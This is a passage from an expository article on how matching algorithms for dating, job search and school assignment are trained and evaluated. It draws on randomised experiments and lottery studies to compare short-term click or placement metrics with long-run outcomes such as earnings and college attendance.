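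Predicting how happy established couples are is easier, but much of the useful information doesn't exist until two people are a couple. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality across 43 longitudinal couples studies* (Joel et al., 2020) pooled data on more than 11,000 couples. It compared two kinds of predictors, facts about each person (such as depression or life satisfaction) and that person's view of the relationship (such as how committed their partner seemed).

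| What the model used | Variation explained at the start of a study | Variation explained at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the individuals | Up to 21% | Up to 12% |
| A person's view of the relationship | Up to 45% | Up to 18% |

Once the models included how someone saw the relationship, adding the partner's answers or facts about the individuals did not improve their predictions. The models also largely failed to predict whether a couple would become happier or less happy over time. The 45% may be inflated, because a person who is happy with a relationship will probably also describe the partner as committed.

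A dating app could in principle use facts about each person before two people meet. But if people with depression tend to have less happy relationships, an app could raise its couples' average happiness in a survey by showing people with depression to fewer users. The survey would leave out the people the app had hidden.

Compatibility may still be predictable. A current language model might infer more from an hour-long interview, or from the way two people write to each other, than a random forest can from questionnaires, so an AI matchmaker such as Tinder's Chemistry may find patterns that the psychologists missed. To show this, it would have to predict who gets on with whom more accurately than a simple rule based on each person's general popularity and pickiness, because a service can get plenty of second dates just by suggesting people whom almost everyone likes.

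The 2020 results also suggest that the best time to predict a couple's future is after they have met. Answers to a survey like Hinge's We Met, or even a conversation long enough to count as a Spark, provide information about the two people together that no profile can. An app could use this information to learn which introductions tend to go well, but it would get the information about any particular couple only after introducing them.

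## Job platforms and what happens to workers' careers

Careers are easier to follow than couples, because many governments record each worker's employer and earnings. Researchers with access to these records can see how a match turned out a year or even ten years later, but platforms usually can't. Sweden's public employment service, for example, linked its job board to national employment registers for an experiment. But according to *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023), European privacy law as usually interpreted didn't let the service use the linked records to run the board. Its recommender learned from clicks instead.

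### What each payment rewards

Employers often pay commercial job sites for clicks, which gives the sites another reason to care about them. The table lists common ways to pay for help finding a job or a worker.

| Who pays, and for what | What brings in more money | What the payment ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, per click | More people opening the advertisement | Whether they apply or are qualified |
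| Employers, per application | More applications | Whether any applicant is suitable |
| Employers, per hire | Filling vacancies quickly | How the worker fares after any refund period |
| Employers, per hour worked through a temporary agency | More hours of agency work | Whether the worker finds a permanent job |
| Job seekers, by subscription | Longer searches | How soon they find a job |
| Governments, from taxes | Meeting whatever targets officials set | Anything outside those targets |

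If employers pay a job site a dollar a click, a vague advertisement that attracts 300 people earns the site $300, while a precise one that attracts 100 earns it $100. But if only three of the 300 are qualified, compared with ten of the 100, the employer would prefer the precise advertisement and may eventually advertise elsewhere.

Job seekers' subscriptions create the same problem as dating subscriptions. But job sites get most of their money from employers, and a satisfied employer comes back with its next vacancy, so they have a stronger commercial reason than dating apps to produce good matches. Employers and workers can disagree, however, about what a good match is. An employer may be happy with an overqualified worker who accepts low pay and stays for years because she can't find anything better.

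Job sites predict quantities similar to the ones they charge for. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) lists the training labels given in published descriptions of several systems. Indeed's system learned from clicks and applications, and LinkedIn's from applications and saved jobs. Recommenders that economists tested with public employment services in Denmark, the Netherlands and France mostly learned from hires.

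This doesn't show that the companies chose their labels to make money, because clicks are also far more plentiful than hires. Bied and colleagues had data on 1.1 million search sessions in one French region but only 75,744 hires. Companies also like quick tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a search tool for recruiters that was tested online for nine working days. The tool improved a measure based on clicks by 17%, but the test was too short to show whether anyone stayed in a job.

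### Why a first job can matter for years

A bad first match would matter less if workers could quickly correct it. Recessions provide some evidence, because students have little control over whether they graduate during one. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) followed Canadian graduates and found that those who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and took about ten to disappear. These graduates tended to start at lower-paying employers and recovered partly by moving to better ones.

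These figures suggest that a graduate who starts at a poor employer may need years to catch up. They don't measure the effect of a bad recommendation, because a recession affects much more than the first match, for example by making raises and promotions scarcer.

Detroit's welfare-to-work programme gives more direct evidence on how the kind of job people find affects them. The city paid contractors to get welfare recipients into work quickly, and about one in five of the resulting jobs was with a temporary agency. Some contractors used temporary agencies much more than others but offered otherwise similar services, and in most districts the city assigned people to contractors in rotation. *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (Autor and Houseman, 2010) therefore compares everyone sent to one contractor with everyone sent to another, including people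 who never got a job, so that differences between the people who get jobs and those who don't aren't mistaken for effects of the jobs.

They used state earnings records for over 37,000 spells in the programme between 1999 and 2003 and followed earnings for two years. The table shows the estimated change in quarterly earnings compared with getting no job through the programme.

| Type of job | Simple comparison | Comparison using the rotation |
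|---|---|---|
| Directly with an employer | +$514 | +$493 |
| Through a temporary agency | +$407 | −$235 |
| Any job | +$493 | +$248 |

Estimates based on the rotation show that direct jobs raised earnings by about half, while agency jobs didn't raise them and may have lowered them. The estimated loss of $235 from agency jobs is only weakly significant, but the 95% confidence interval rules out a gain of more than $5 a quarter. In the simple comparison, by contrast, agency jobs look almost as good as direct ones.

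Autor and Houseman found that direct jobs helped mostly because people stayed in them or moved to other stable jobs. Agency jobs tended to lead to more agency work, which crowded out direct employment. The estimates apply to people whose type of job depended on their contractor, so agency work may still help others. Several earlier studies in the United States and Europe found that agency work helped, though most of them lacked anything close to random assignment. The benefit of direct jobs also began to shrink after the fifth quarter, so it may not have lasted ten years.

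Placement rates alone would not have shown any of this. If one contractor placed 50 of every 100 people directly with employers, and another placed 30 directly and 30 through temp agencies, the second would have the higher placement rate. But by Autor and Houseman's estimates, it would raise average earnings by only $77 per person per quarter, compared with $247 for the first.

The real contractors disagreed about whether agency jobs helped, and they had no good way to find out because they couldn't see the state's earnings records and followed only the people they had placed, for a short time. An algorithm trained on hires has the same problem if it counts every hire equally.

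### What happened when platforms changed their recommendations

The Swedish experiment measured the effects of a recommender on a national job board from April 2021 to March 2022, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The software recommended vacancies that people with similar click histories had looked at. The researchers randomly chose which users saw recommendations and which vacancies could appear in them.

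People who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often, but they clicked slightly less on everything else, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Their employment rose by 0.65% within six months of first seeing the recommendations, which means that for every 1,000 people who would have had a job anyway, six or seven more had one. Le Barbanchon later put the increase at 0.6% in *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* The gain per person is small, but showing recommendations to another user costs very little.

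Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that job seekers sent 9% more applications to recommended vacancies. If the extra applications had succeeded as often as the ones people would have sent anyway, employment in those jobs would have risen by 3.1%. It rose by about 2%, mainly because the extra applications were for jobs that were harder to get. Employers whose vacancies were eligible for recommendation received 2% more applications but didn't hire significantly more people. A site that charged employers for each application would therefore have benefited more clearly than the employers did.

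The employment gains were about twice as large for young, unemployed and less educated people. They were also larger when the software recommended jobs farther from home or in a less familiar occupation, which suggests that some people search too narrowly.

Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tested this idea in Edinburgh, where about 300 job seekers came to a computer room every week for twelve weeks to look for real jobs. Half of them received suggestions of other occupations that might suit them. This half considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly. The study was too small to provide much evidence on whether they found more jobs.

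In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in France that randomised about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. They recommended employers that were likely to be hiring, whether or not those employers had advertised a vacancy. Applications to recommended employers were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average employer, but few people followed the recommendations, so the rate at which people found short-term work rose by only 1%.

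That result covers only one type of contract. An earlier report on the project, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* by Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, instead emphasised a 2% rise in job finding among women. These shifting results are a reason for caution about any single figure. The Detroit study also suggests that more short-term work doesn't necessarily lead to better careers.

In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members, which led some to form more weak ties (connections with people outside their usual circle) and others to form more strong ones. Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves. A new contact was most useful when the two people had about ten connections in common.

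A simple comparison of members would have suggested that strong ties were best. Random assignment reversed that answer, as the rotation did in Detroit. LinkedIn's software affected who got jobs, even though it had been predicting only whether members would send and accept invitations and how much they would interact afterwards.

| Experiment | What the researchers or platform suggested | Latest outcome measured |
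|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Vacancies | Employment within six months |
| Edinburgh | Occupations | Interviews during twelve weeks of searching |
| France | Employers | Finding a job |
| LinkedIn, 2015 | Contacts | Joining a contact's employer, at least a year after connecting |
| LinkedIn, 2019 | Contacts | Job applications over three months |

These experiments show that recommendations can help people find work, but they don't show whether the work is better. The Swedish registers include monthly earnings, so researchers could in principle check what the same people earn in 2031.

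### Training on hires or on preferences

The French public employment service has also tested what its recommenders should predict. Bied and colleagues start with a model in which a job seeker sees one vacancy at a time. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so she applies only if the job seems good enough to be worth the risk. The value to her of seeing a vacancy is then:

value = (chance she applies) × (chance she gets the job if she applies) × (average gain if she gets it)

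The software can't observe the gain directly. But people are more likely to apply for jobs that would make them much better off, so it can estimate the gain from the chance of applying. If *a* is the chance that she applies and *p* is her chance of success if she does, then under a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the value is proportional to:

*p* × −ln(1 − *a*)

The table applies this to four jobs for an imaginary history graduate.

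| Job | *a* | *p* | Chance of a hire (*a* × *p*) | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum curator | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0092 |
| Archivist | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.0139 |
| Office administrator | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0116 |
| Call-centre agent | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.0061 |

The archive job is worth the most to her, but software that maximised applications would show her the museum job first. If it ranked jobs only by her chance of being hired if she applied, it would show the call centre job first, and if it maximised hires, it would show the office job first.

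The French service started with two recommenders. One was trained on past hires. The other scored how well each vacancy fitted what job seekers had said they wanted, which Bied and colleagues treat as a rough measure of preferences. The two ranked jobs very differently. On average, the hire-based recommender's top job ranked 2,027th on the preference-based list, and the preference-based recommender's top job ranked 4,403rd on the hire-based list.

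Occupation and skills make up about two-thirds of the preference score, the lowest wage the person would accept makes up 6.6%, and the length and type of contract make up just 0.3%. This recommender would therefore barely distinguish between a permanent job and a temporary one, even for someone who had asked for a permanent job.

In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers in the Lyon region each received ten recommendations. Some lists came from one of the two recommenders and others from a mixture of both. One mixture kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring prospects, then ranked them by preference score. It got the highest ratings and the most clicks, about 15% more than the preference score alone. Only three people were hired for a job they had been recommended, which was too few to compare the lists by hires.

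In June 2023, Bied and colleagues tested newer recommenders on another 30,973 people. One predicted applications, and another combined information on hires, applications and preferences. Both led to roughly twice as many applications as the preference score. Hires were again too rare for a clear comparison, so they used their model to estimate each list's value to job seekers. The combined recommender came close to the best possible ranking, and the one that predicted applications was only slightly worse.

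This is fairly good news for companies that can't measure welfare directly. In reality, people apply for fewer than 1% of recommended jobs. When *a* is that small, the last two columns of the table are almost the same, so predicting hires is nearly as good as predicting value. (The imaginary graduate is much keener to apply than most real people.)

But in this model, a job's value depends on how attractive it looks to someone deciding whether to apply. A job that looks promising but leads nowhere would score as well as an equally attractive one that leads to a good career. The experiments show how to help people get jobs they want, but not how those jobs turn out.

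A recommender can also predict hires well without helping people. An earlier paper from the project, *Designing labor market recommender systems*, reports that its algorithm put the job a person went on to get among its top 100 recommendations 57% of the time, but many of those people had found the job without its help. A recommender could score perfectly on this test by showing everyone the job they were about to find anyway.

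### When many people apply for the same vacancy

Job recommenders can send too many people to the same vacancy, even when it suits each of them. If 500 people apply for one job, 499 will waste an application, while similar vacancies nearby may stay empty. Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023), in *ReCon*, call this congestion. They reduce it using optimal transport, a mathematical method for assigning things from one group to another with the lowest total penalty. Their method balances how well each vacancy suits a person against how evenly it spreads people across vacancies.

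Bied and colleagues leave congestion out of their model, so the ranking that is best for each person may not be best for everyone together. Behaghel and colleagues instead chose the recommendations in their French trial to maximise total expected employment.

Congestion can also cause displacement. To measure it, researchers need some places where nobody gets help.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment in 235 areas of France. They randomly varied the share of eligible young graduates who were offered intensive help finding work, from none in some areas to all in others. Private agencies, paid partly by results, provided the help. After eight months, graduates who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those in the same area who weren't. But part of this gain came from taking jobs the other graduates would otherwise have got, especially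 where jobs were scarce. The gain was also temporary, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

Online advice can have the same problem. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites work by Steffen Altmann and colleagues, who gave such advice to job seekers on a large scale. The gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received it.

The Swedish results are more encouraging. Le Barbanchon and colleagues kept some local job markets free of recommendations and found no sign of large displacement elsewhere. Job seekers who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get a given job if the board was recommending it to others. This effect accounted for only about 0.05 percentage points of the 2% net gain.

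Scale probably explains much of the difference. The French programme gave intensive help to a narrow group who wanted similar jobs, while the Swedish board gave each person slightly different suggestions from hundreds of thousands of vacancies. The Swedish suggestions also raised employment by less than 1%, so even if much of that gain came from displacing other job seekers, the loss to any one of them would be tiny and hard to detect. The suggestions worked better when they pointed to less popular vacancies, as one would expect if competition matters.

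### AI interviewers

Recommenders affect which jobs people apply for, and AI interviewers can then affect who gets them. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested an AI interviewer in the Philippines with a recruitment company that handled about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. The company randomly assigned most applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews, checked standard test results and decided whom to hire.

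| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still employed after one month | 82% | 82% |

Only 15% of the recruiters had predicted that the AI would lead to more offers, and 48% had predicted that fewer of its recruits would stay. The AI's interviews covered more topics and contained more of the back-and-forth that usually went with an offer.

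Applicants interviewed by the AI were 17% more likely to be working a month later because more of them started the job. The last row, calculated from the numbers of people in the rows above it, shows that people who started were equally likely to stay whether or not the AI had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure includes people who accepted an offer and never started.

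This is still a good result, because the company hired more people without an increase in early departures. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of the paper, also report that the workers were no less productive. But a month is very short, and many customer service workers leave within a year. (After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which the paper discloses.)

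The extra hires were also possible because the recruiters judged each applicant against a fixed standard. An employer with one vacancy can't hire 12% more people, however good its interviews are. Better interviews can only lead it to choose a different person, who may or may not be a better match.

Applicants seemed fairly happy with the AI. When they had a choice, 78% picked it, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Among applicants surveyed afterwards, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. But 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7%.

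Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, found a larger burden on applicants. In two experiments, candidates whom recruiters chose using AI interviews were 17.5 to 20 percentage points more likely to pass a final interview with a human than candidates chosen from their résumés. The human interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been chosen. These estimates are imprecise, and the larger one isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the people invited to an AI interview, 75% never completed it. An AI can interview a thousand people for little more than the cost of interviewing ten, so employers have less reason to be selective about whose time they take up.

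### AI-written applications and job agents

Job seekers use AI too, and its effect seems to depend on how many of them have it. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied nearly half a million job seekers on an online work platform and gave some of them software that improved the writing in their résumés. The software made them 8% more likely to get hired, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. But they were competing with job seekers on the same platform who got no help, so some of the gain may have come from taking jobs those people would have gotten.

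Employers may learn less from a polished application when nearly everyone can produce one. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied proposals on Freelancer.com. Before ChatGPT, employers strongly preferred applicants who tailored their proposals to the job, since this took effort and tended to indicate ability. After ChatGPT, they no longer did. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from written applications. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is only a simulation, and employers can use other signals such as tests and interviews, but it shows how a tool that helps each applicant can make matches worse overall.

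AI agents that find vacancies and apply on a person's behalf could push the number of applications much higher still. If 1,000 people in a town with 100 vacancies each apply for ten jobs, each vacancy gets 100 applications on average. If their agents apply for all 100 jobs, each vacancy gets 1,000, and the average application's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1% because there are still only 100 jobs. A site that charges employers per application could bill for ten times as many, at least until employers refused to pay.

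Employers would probably respond by screening more applicants automatically. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* warns that employers, too, may all pursue the same few candidates if they use the same hiring algorithm. Employers might also require more AI interviews. Aka and Palikot found that completing one was a better sign of people's motivation to find a job than of how well they would have done in it. Completing an interview would stop being a sign of motivation if agents could attend the interviews too.

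An agent could instead help its user apply for fewer and better jobs. It could ask what she wants from her career, look up how long people stay with each employer, and recommend five vacancies rather than applying for a hundred. But if everyone else's agent applies for everything, she could miss out on a job by applying for only a few. A platform could prevent this by capping each person's weekly applications, but a platform that charges per application would lose money.

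## School assignment by stated preference

A public school authority earns nothing extra when disappointed families apply again, so it avoids most of the conflicts of interest found in dating and recruitment. But its software is designed to give families the schools on their lists rather than to improve pupils' long-run outcomes, and a school that a family ranks highly may not be the one that helps the child most ten years later.

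### How deferred acceptance works

Many cities assign school places by deferred acceptance, the Gale-Shapley procedure that Hinge says it uses to match daters. Pupils apply to schools, and each school ranks its applicants by priorities such as living nearby or having a sibling there. Some schools also consider grades, and random numbers break ties.

Suppose three pupils apply to three schools with one place each.

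| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Ben's ranking | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Cleo's ranking | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Priority at Hill | Amy | Cleo | Ben |
| Priority at Lake | Ben | Cleo | Amy |
| Priority at Park | Cleo | Amy | Ben |

1. Amy and Ben apply to Hill, and Cleo applies to Lake. Hill provisionally keeps Amy and rejects Ben. Lake provisionally keeps Cleo.
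2. Ben applies to Lake, his second choice. He has higher priority there than Cleo, so Lake keeps him and rejects her.
3. Cleo applies to Hill, which rejects her because Amy has higher priority.
4. Cleo applies to Park, which has a free place. Every pupil now has a school, so the provisional places become final.

This assignment is stable, because no pupil prefers another school that has a free place or has accepted someone with lower priority than hers. Cleo would rather be at Lake or Hill, but the pupils there have higher priority. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, who published the procedure in 1962, proved that it gives every pupil the best school she could get in any stable assignment.

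Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, meaning that no pupil can get a better school by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. An older procedure called immediate acceptance, which Boston once used, lacks this property because every acceptance is final. Under this procedure, Cleo in the example would get Lake in the first round. Ben would lose Hill to Amy, find Lake full and end up at Park, although he has the highest priority at Lake. He could have had Lake by ranking it first.

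Ranking schools honestly is completely safe only if pupils can list every school they would accept. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) gives limits of 12 schools in Washington, 20 in Chicago and, until 2024, 12 in New York. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2017) that 72% of New York applicants in the mid-2000s listed fewer than 12, so the limit gave them no reason to lie. But a pupil who lists only very popular schools can end up without a place. About 82% of New York's applicants got a place in the main round and 8% in a second round, and officials placed the other 10%.

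Even an honest ranking leaves out how strongly a pupil prefers one school to another. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, shows that immediate acceptance can sometimes do better than deferred acceptance for this reason. Suppose three pupils all rank Hill first, Lake second and Park third, and the schools have no priorities. Amy and Ben value the schools at 9, 3 and 0, while Cleo values them at 7, 5 and 0. Deferred acceptance gives each pupil an equal chance of each school, worth 4 on average. Under immediate acceptance, Cleo can guarantee herself Lake, worth 5 to her, by ranking it first. Amy and Ben then each have an even chance of Hill or Park, worth 4.5 on average. All three gain because Cleo gives up her chance of Hill, which the other two value more.

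To benefit from this, Cleo has to guess correctly what the others will do, and real families often misjudge their chances. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) estimated that switching to deferred acceptance would make families better off, given the mistakes they actually make. Assuming that families knew their chances would have led to the opposite conclusion.

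### Do families choose effective schools?

Giving families their top choices would also serve their children's long-run interests if families preferred the schools that helped their children most. In studies of families' rankings, parents consistently prefer schools that are close to home and have high test scores (Harris and Larsen 2019). But high scores may come from able pupils rather than good teaching.

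A school's value added is its causal effect on its pupils. Suppose Hill's pupils average 73 in an exam but would have averaged 75 at a typical school, while Lake's pupils average 61 but would have averaged 55. Hill's average score is 12 points higher, but its value added is −2 and Lake's is +6.

Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues estimated value added for 316 New York high schools, using data on more than 250,000 applicants. They split each school's average result into three parts:

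average result = peer quality + the school's average effect + how well it suits its own pupils

Peer quality is how well a school's pupils would have done at an average school. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually estimate it by comparing pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier scores, but these pupils may still differ in motivation. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues also used the lists of schools families submitted, assuming that pupils who wanted similar schools were alike in other ways too. They checked their estimates against random tie-breaking at some schools and found little bias in the estimated effects on test scores and graduation. However, these checks were too weak to detect small errors and couldn't cover college attendance.

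Popular schools tended to be more effective. A school one standard deviation above average in its effect on maths scores was 0.24 standard deviations more popular, compared with 0.42 for a school one standard deviation above average in peer quality. But among schools with equally able pupils, families showed no preference for the more effective ones. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues found much the same for effects on graduation and college attendance, and among both richer and poorer families. Families also didn't favour schools that particularly suited children like their own.

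By these estimates, the average pupil would score more than half a standard deviation higher in maths at the most effective school available than at her first choice. The whole city couldn't gain that much, because the best schools don't have room for everyone and might become less effective if their intake changed.

Parents may still care about teaching. Schools with more able pupils tend to be more effective (a correlation of 0.59), so judging a school by its pupils is a reasonable shortcut. At the time, the city's directory and annual reports gave pass rates and graduation rates but no measure of pupils' progress. Some parents may also simply want able classmates for their children.

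These preferences mean that a school can attract more applicants by recruiting stronger pupils than by improving lessons. The share of New York programmes that selected pupils by criteria such as grades and test scores rose from 36.8% in 2003–04 to 40.3% two years later. This is only suggestive evidence that schools compete for stronger pupils, but if they do, each school gains able pupils at the expense of other schools.

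In Trinidad and Tobago, by contrast, *What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) found that parents preferred schools that raised scores in important exams, even among schools with similar pupils and similar average results. The education ministry there also uses deferred acceptance, with priorities based on an exam that pupils take at about 11. The study linked the records of about 320,000 applicants to later exams, arrests, births and formal employment.

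In the current version of the study, Beuermann and colleagues find that parents also choose schools that reduce crime and teenage motherhood and lead more pupils into formal jobs. Parents of low-achieving children respond relatively more to these effects, while parents of high achievers respond more to effects on exams. The 2018 draft reported that parents of low achievers hardly responded to schools' effects, so the finding about these parents seems to depend on details of the analysis.

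Beuermann and colleagues suggest two reasons why their findings differ from New York's. One is that Trinidad publishes both the entrance scores of each school's new pupils and the school's final exam results, so parents can roughly work out value added for themselves. The other is that New York's estimates may contain small errors. When Beuermann and colleagues deliberately added small errors to their own estimates, the new estimates still had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals. But with the new estimates, parents no longer seemed to value effectiveness once the analysis took schools' average results into account.

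New York's lottery checks can't rule out errors that small. If the first explanation is right, though, a city can easily fix the problem by publishing pupils' progress alongside their results, as New York has since begun to do.

### What admission lotteries reveal

When a school has more applicants than places, a random number often decides between pupils with the same priority. Winners and losers are then alike on average, so a large enough difference in how they fare later must come from the offer. Some winners go elsewhere, however, and some losers get in another way. Researchers correct for this as follows:

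effect of attending = (winners' average − losers' average) / (share of winners attending − share of losers attending)

Suppose 70% of lottery winners and 20% of losers attended the school, and 50% of winners and 46% of losers go to college. For pupils whose attendance depended on the lottery, attending the school then raises the chance of going to college by 4 / 0.5 = 8 percentage points.

Deming's *Better Schools, Less Crime?* compares pupils who won and lost lotteries for places at their first-choice schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. Seven years later, among pupils at high risk of offending, winners had committed about 50% less crime than losers. Among high-risk boys in high school, winning reduced felony arrests from 77 to 43 per 100 pupils, according to Education Next's *School Choice Program Found to Reduce Crime and its Related Social Cost*. Most of the reduction came after the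 pupils had left the school. Yet Deming reports in Education Next's *Does School Choice Reduce Crime?* that winning had no detectable effect on test scores.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime-prevention programmes, nevertheless rates the Charlotte lottery "Ineffective". Across all pupils, winners' crimes carried lighter sentences overall, but the difference in the number of arrests wasn't statistically significant. This rating is compatible with an effect on high-risk pupils, since most pupils were unlikely to commit a serious crime whichever school they attended. But a result for one group is weaker evidence than a result for all pupils would be.

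Deming, Hastings and colleagues (2014), in *School Choice, School Quality, and Postsecondary Attainment*, found that Charlotte's lottery winners also got further in higher education. The gains were mostly among girls, and they were larger when the new school was measurably better than the alternative. An early draft, quoted in the blog post *School Choice Reduces Crime, Increases College-Attendance, and Makes Your Breath Smell Better*, gives figures for pupils from neighbourhoods with the weakest schools. Girls who won were 12 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college. Boys who won were 13 points more likely to finish high school but less likely to attend a four-year college.

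Getting into a school their family chose doesn't always help pupils. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters (2018) studied lotteries for Louisiana vouchers that pay for poorer pupils to attend private schools. Using a voucher lowered maths scores by about 0.4 standard deviations after a year, perhaps partly because weaker private schools were keener to join the programme. This is a large loss, but one year's scores don't show how those pupils will fare as adults.

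In Boston, test scores were a very poor guide to later outcomes. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2022) followed 4,215 children who applied for public preschool between 1997 and 2003 and whose chance of a place depended partly on a random number. Some children were more likely to get an offer than others because they had listed different preschools and had different admission priorities. Gray-Lobe and colleagues therefore calculated each child's chance from the algorithm's rules and compared only children with the same chance.

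| Outcome | Average without an offer | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|
| State maths tests, grades 3 to 10 | 0.22 SD below the state average | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| State English tests, grades 3 to 10 | 0.28 SD below the state average | +0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Good discipline in middle school | 0 | −0.01 SD (not significant) |
| Good discipline in high school | 0 | +0.17 SD |
| Took the SAT, a college admission test | 69% | +8.5 points |
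| Finished high school | 64% | +6.0 points |
| Started college on time | 46% | +8.3 points |

(SD stands for standard deviations, and the discipline index sets the average for children without an offer at zero.)

Many children who lost the lottery went to another preschool, so the comparison is with a mix of other preschools and no preschool. Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimate very roughly that only 38% of the children who filled new public places would otherwise have had no preschool. Unlike in Charlotte, the estimated effect on starting college was larger for boys than for girls, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

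These lotteries measure how a place affects the child who gets it, but not how much a different algorithm could improve outcomes with the same number of places. Boston could have sent more pupils to college by opening more preschools.

### How early anyone could have known

By eighth grade, Boston's preschools had not measurably changed children's test scores, discipline or likelihood of repeating a grade. The first clear signs of an effect came in high school, a decade or more after the children had started preschool. If the city had judged the preschools by third-grade test scores, it would have concluded that they did nothing.

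Children who attended the same programme more recently made academic and behavioural gains during the preschool year, but the academic gains had vanished by third grade. A test after a few months may therefore predict college better than one after four years. Gray-Lobe and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no such early scores for the children they followed.

In a randomised trial of Tennessee's preschool programme, the children who attended had lower test scores than the others by sixth grade. The increase in college attendance in Boston is not a good reason to expect the same for these children, or to assume that every programme with poor scores will succeed later.

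Test scores seem to be more useful for some outcomes than for others. In New York, schools that raised maths scores also tended to raise graduation and college attendance. In Trinidad, schools that raised test scores were barely more likely than others to help pupils finish school, avoid teenage motherhood or get a formal job. Beuermann's 2022 summary for the Inter-American Development Bank puts the correlations between schools' effects on test scores and their effects on these outcomes between 0.04 and 0.15.

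Rose, Schellenberg and Shemtov, in *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, found a similar pattern among teachers in North Carolina. Teachers who raised test scores were no better than others at reducing pupils' later arrests, but teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance were better. Schools usually record suspensions and attendance, so an authority could look at them alongside test scores at little extra cost.

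### Better information for the same algorithm

An authority can also help families write better lists without changing its algorithm. Suppose a family lists three popular schools where the child's chances of admission are 30%, 20% and 10%. If those chances are independent, the risk of getting into none of them is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Adding a fourth school with a 60% chance cuts the risk to about 20%. The application website can estimate this risk and warn the family while they can still change the list.

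Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues tested such warnings in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut (*Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, 2021). Of the applicants with risky lists, 22% added schools in response. Doing so cut their risk of having no place by 58%, and they enrolled at schools whose value added for test scores was 0.10 standard deviations higher. The warnings were about risk rather than school quality, so this gain presumably came from avoiding the less effective schools that still had places at the end.

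Some of this gain may have come from displacing other pupils. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) gives a small example in which a pupil lists only one school and goes unplaced while a place elsewhere stays empty. When she gets her second choice instead, another pupil loses his first choice to someone with higher priority.

Families may also benefit from knowing how schools would rank them. In a laboratory experiment, *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) found that participants generally did better when this information was more precise, although they still did worse than theory predicted. New York now has an official tool that uses a pupil's lottery number to predict her chance of an offer from a school. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, theorists have done little to establish whether revealing lottery numbers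 beforehand is better than hiding them.

Chile has tried similar advice for college applicants. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2024) found in surveys that 40% of students didn't apply to their preferred college and major. Only a tenth of these students, or 4% of the total, would definitely have gained by adding it to their list. Most of the others probably had little chance of getting in. Chile's education ministry then gave applicants personalised information about their chances and about the programmes. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, a later paper on the project, reports that this made students who previously had no place 44% more likely to get one.

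Ye's *Improving College Choice in Centralized Admissions* reports an experiment with 32,834 students in one of China's poorest provinces. Some got a guidebook on using predicted admission chances to choose colleges, and others got both the guidebook and a workshop. Among students who followed the advice, the academic match with their college improved by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, while their preferences for colleges and majors changed little.

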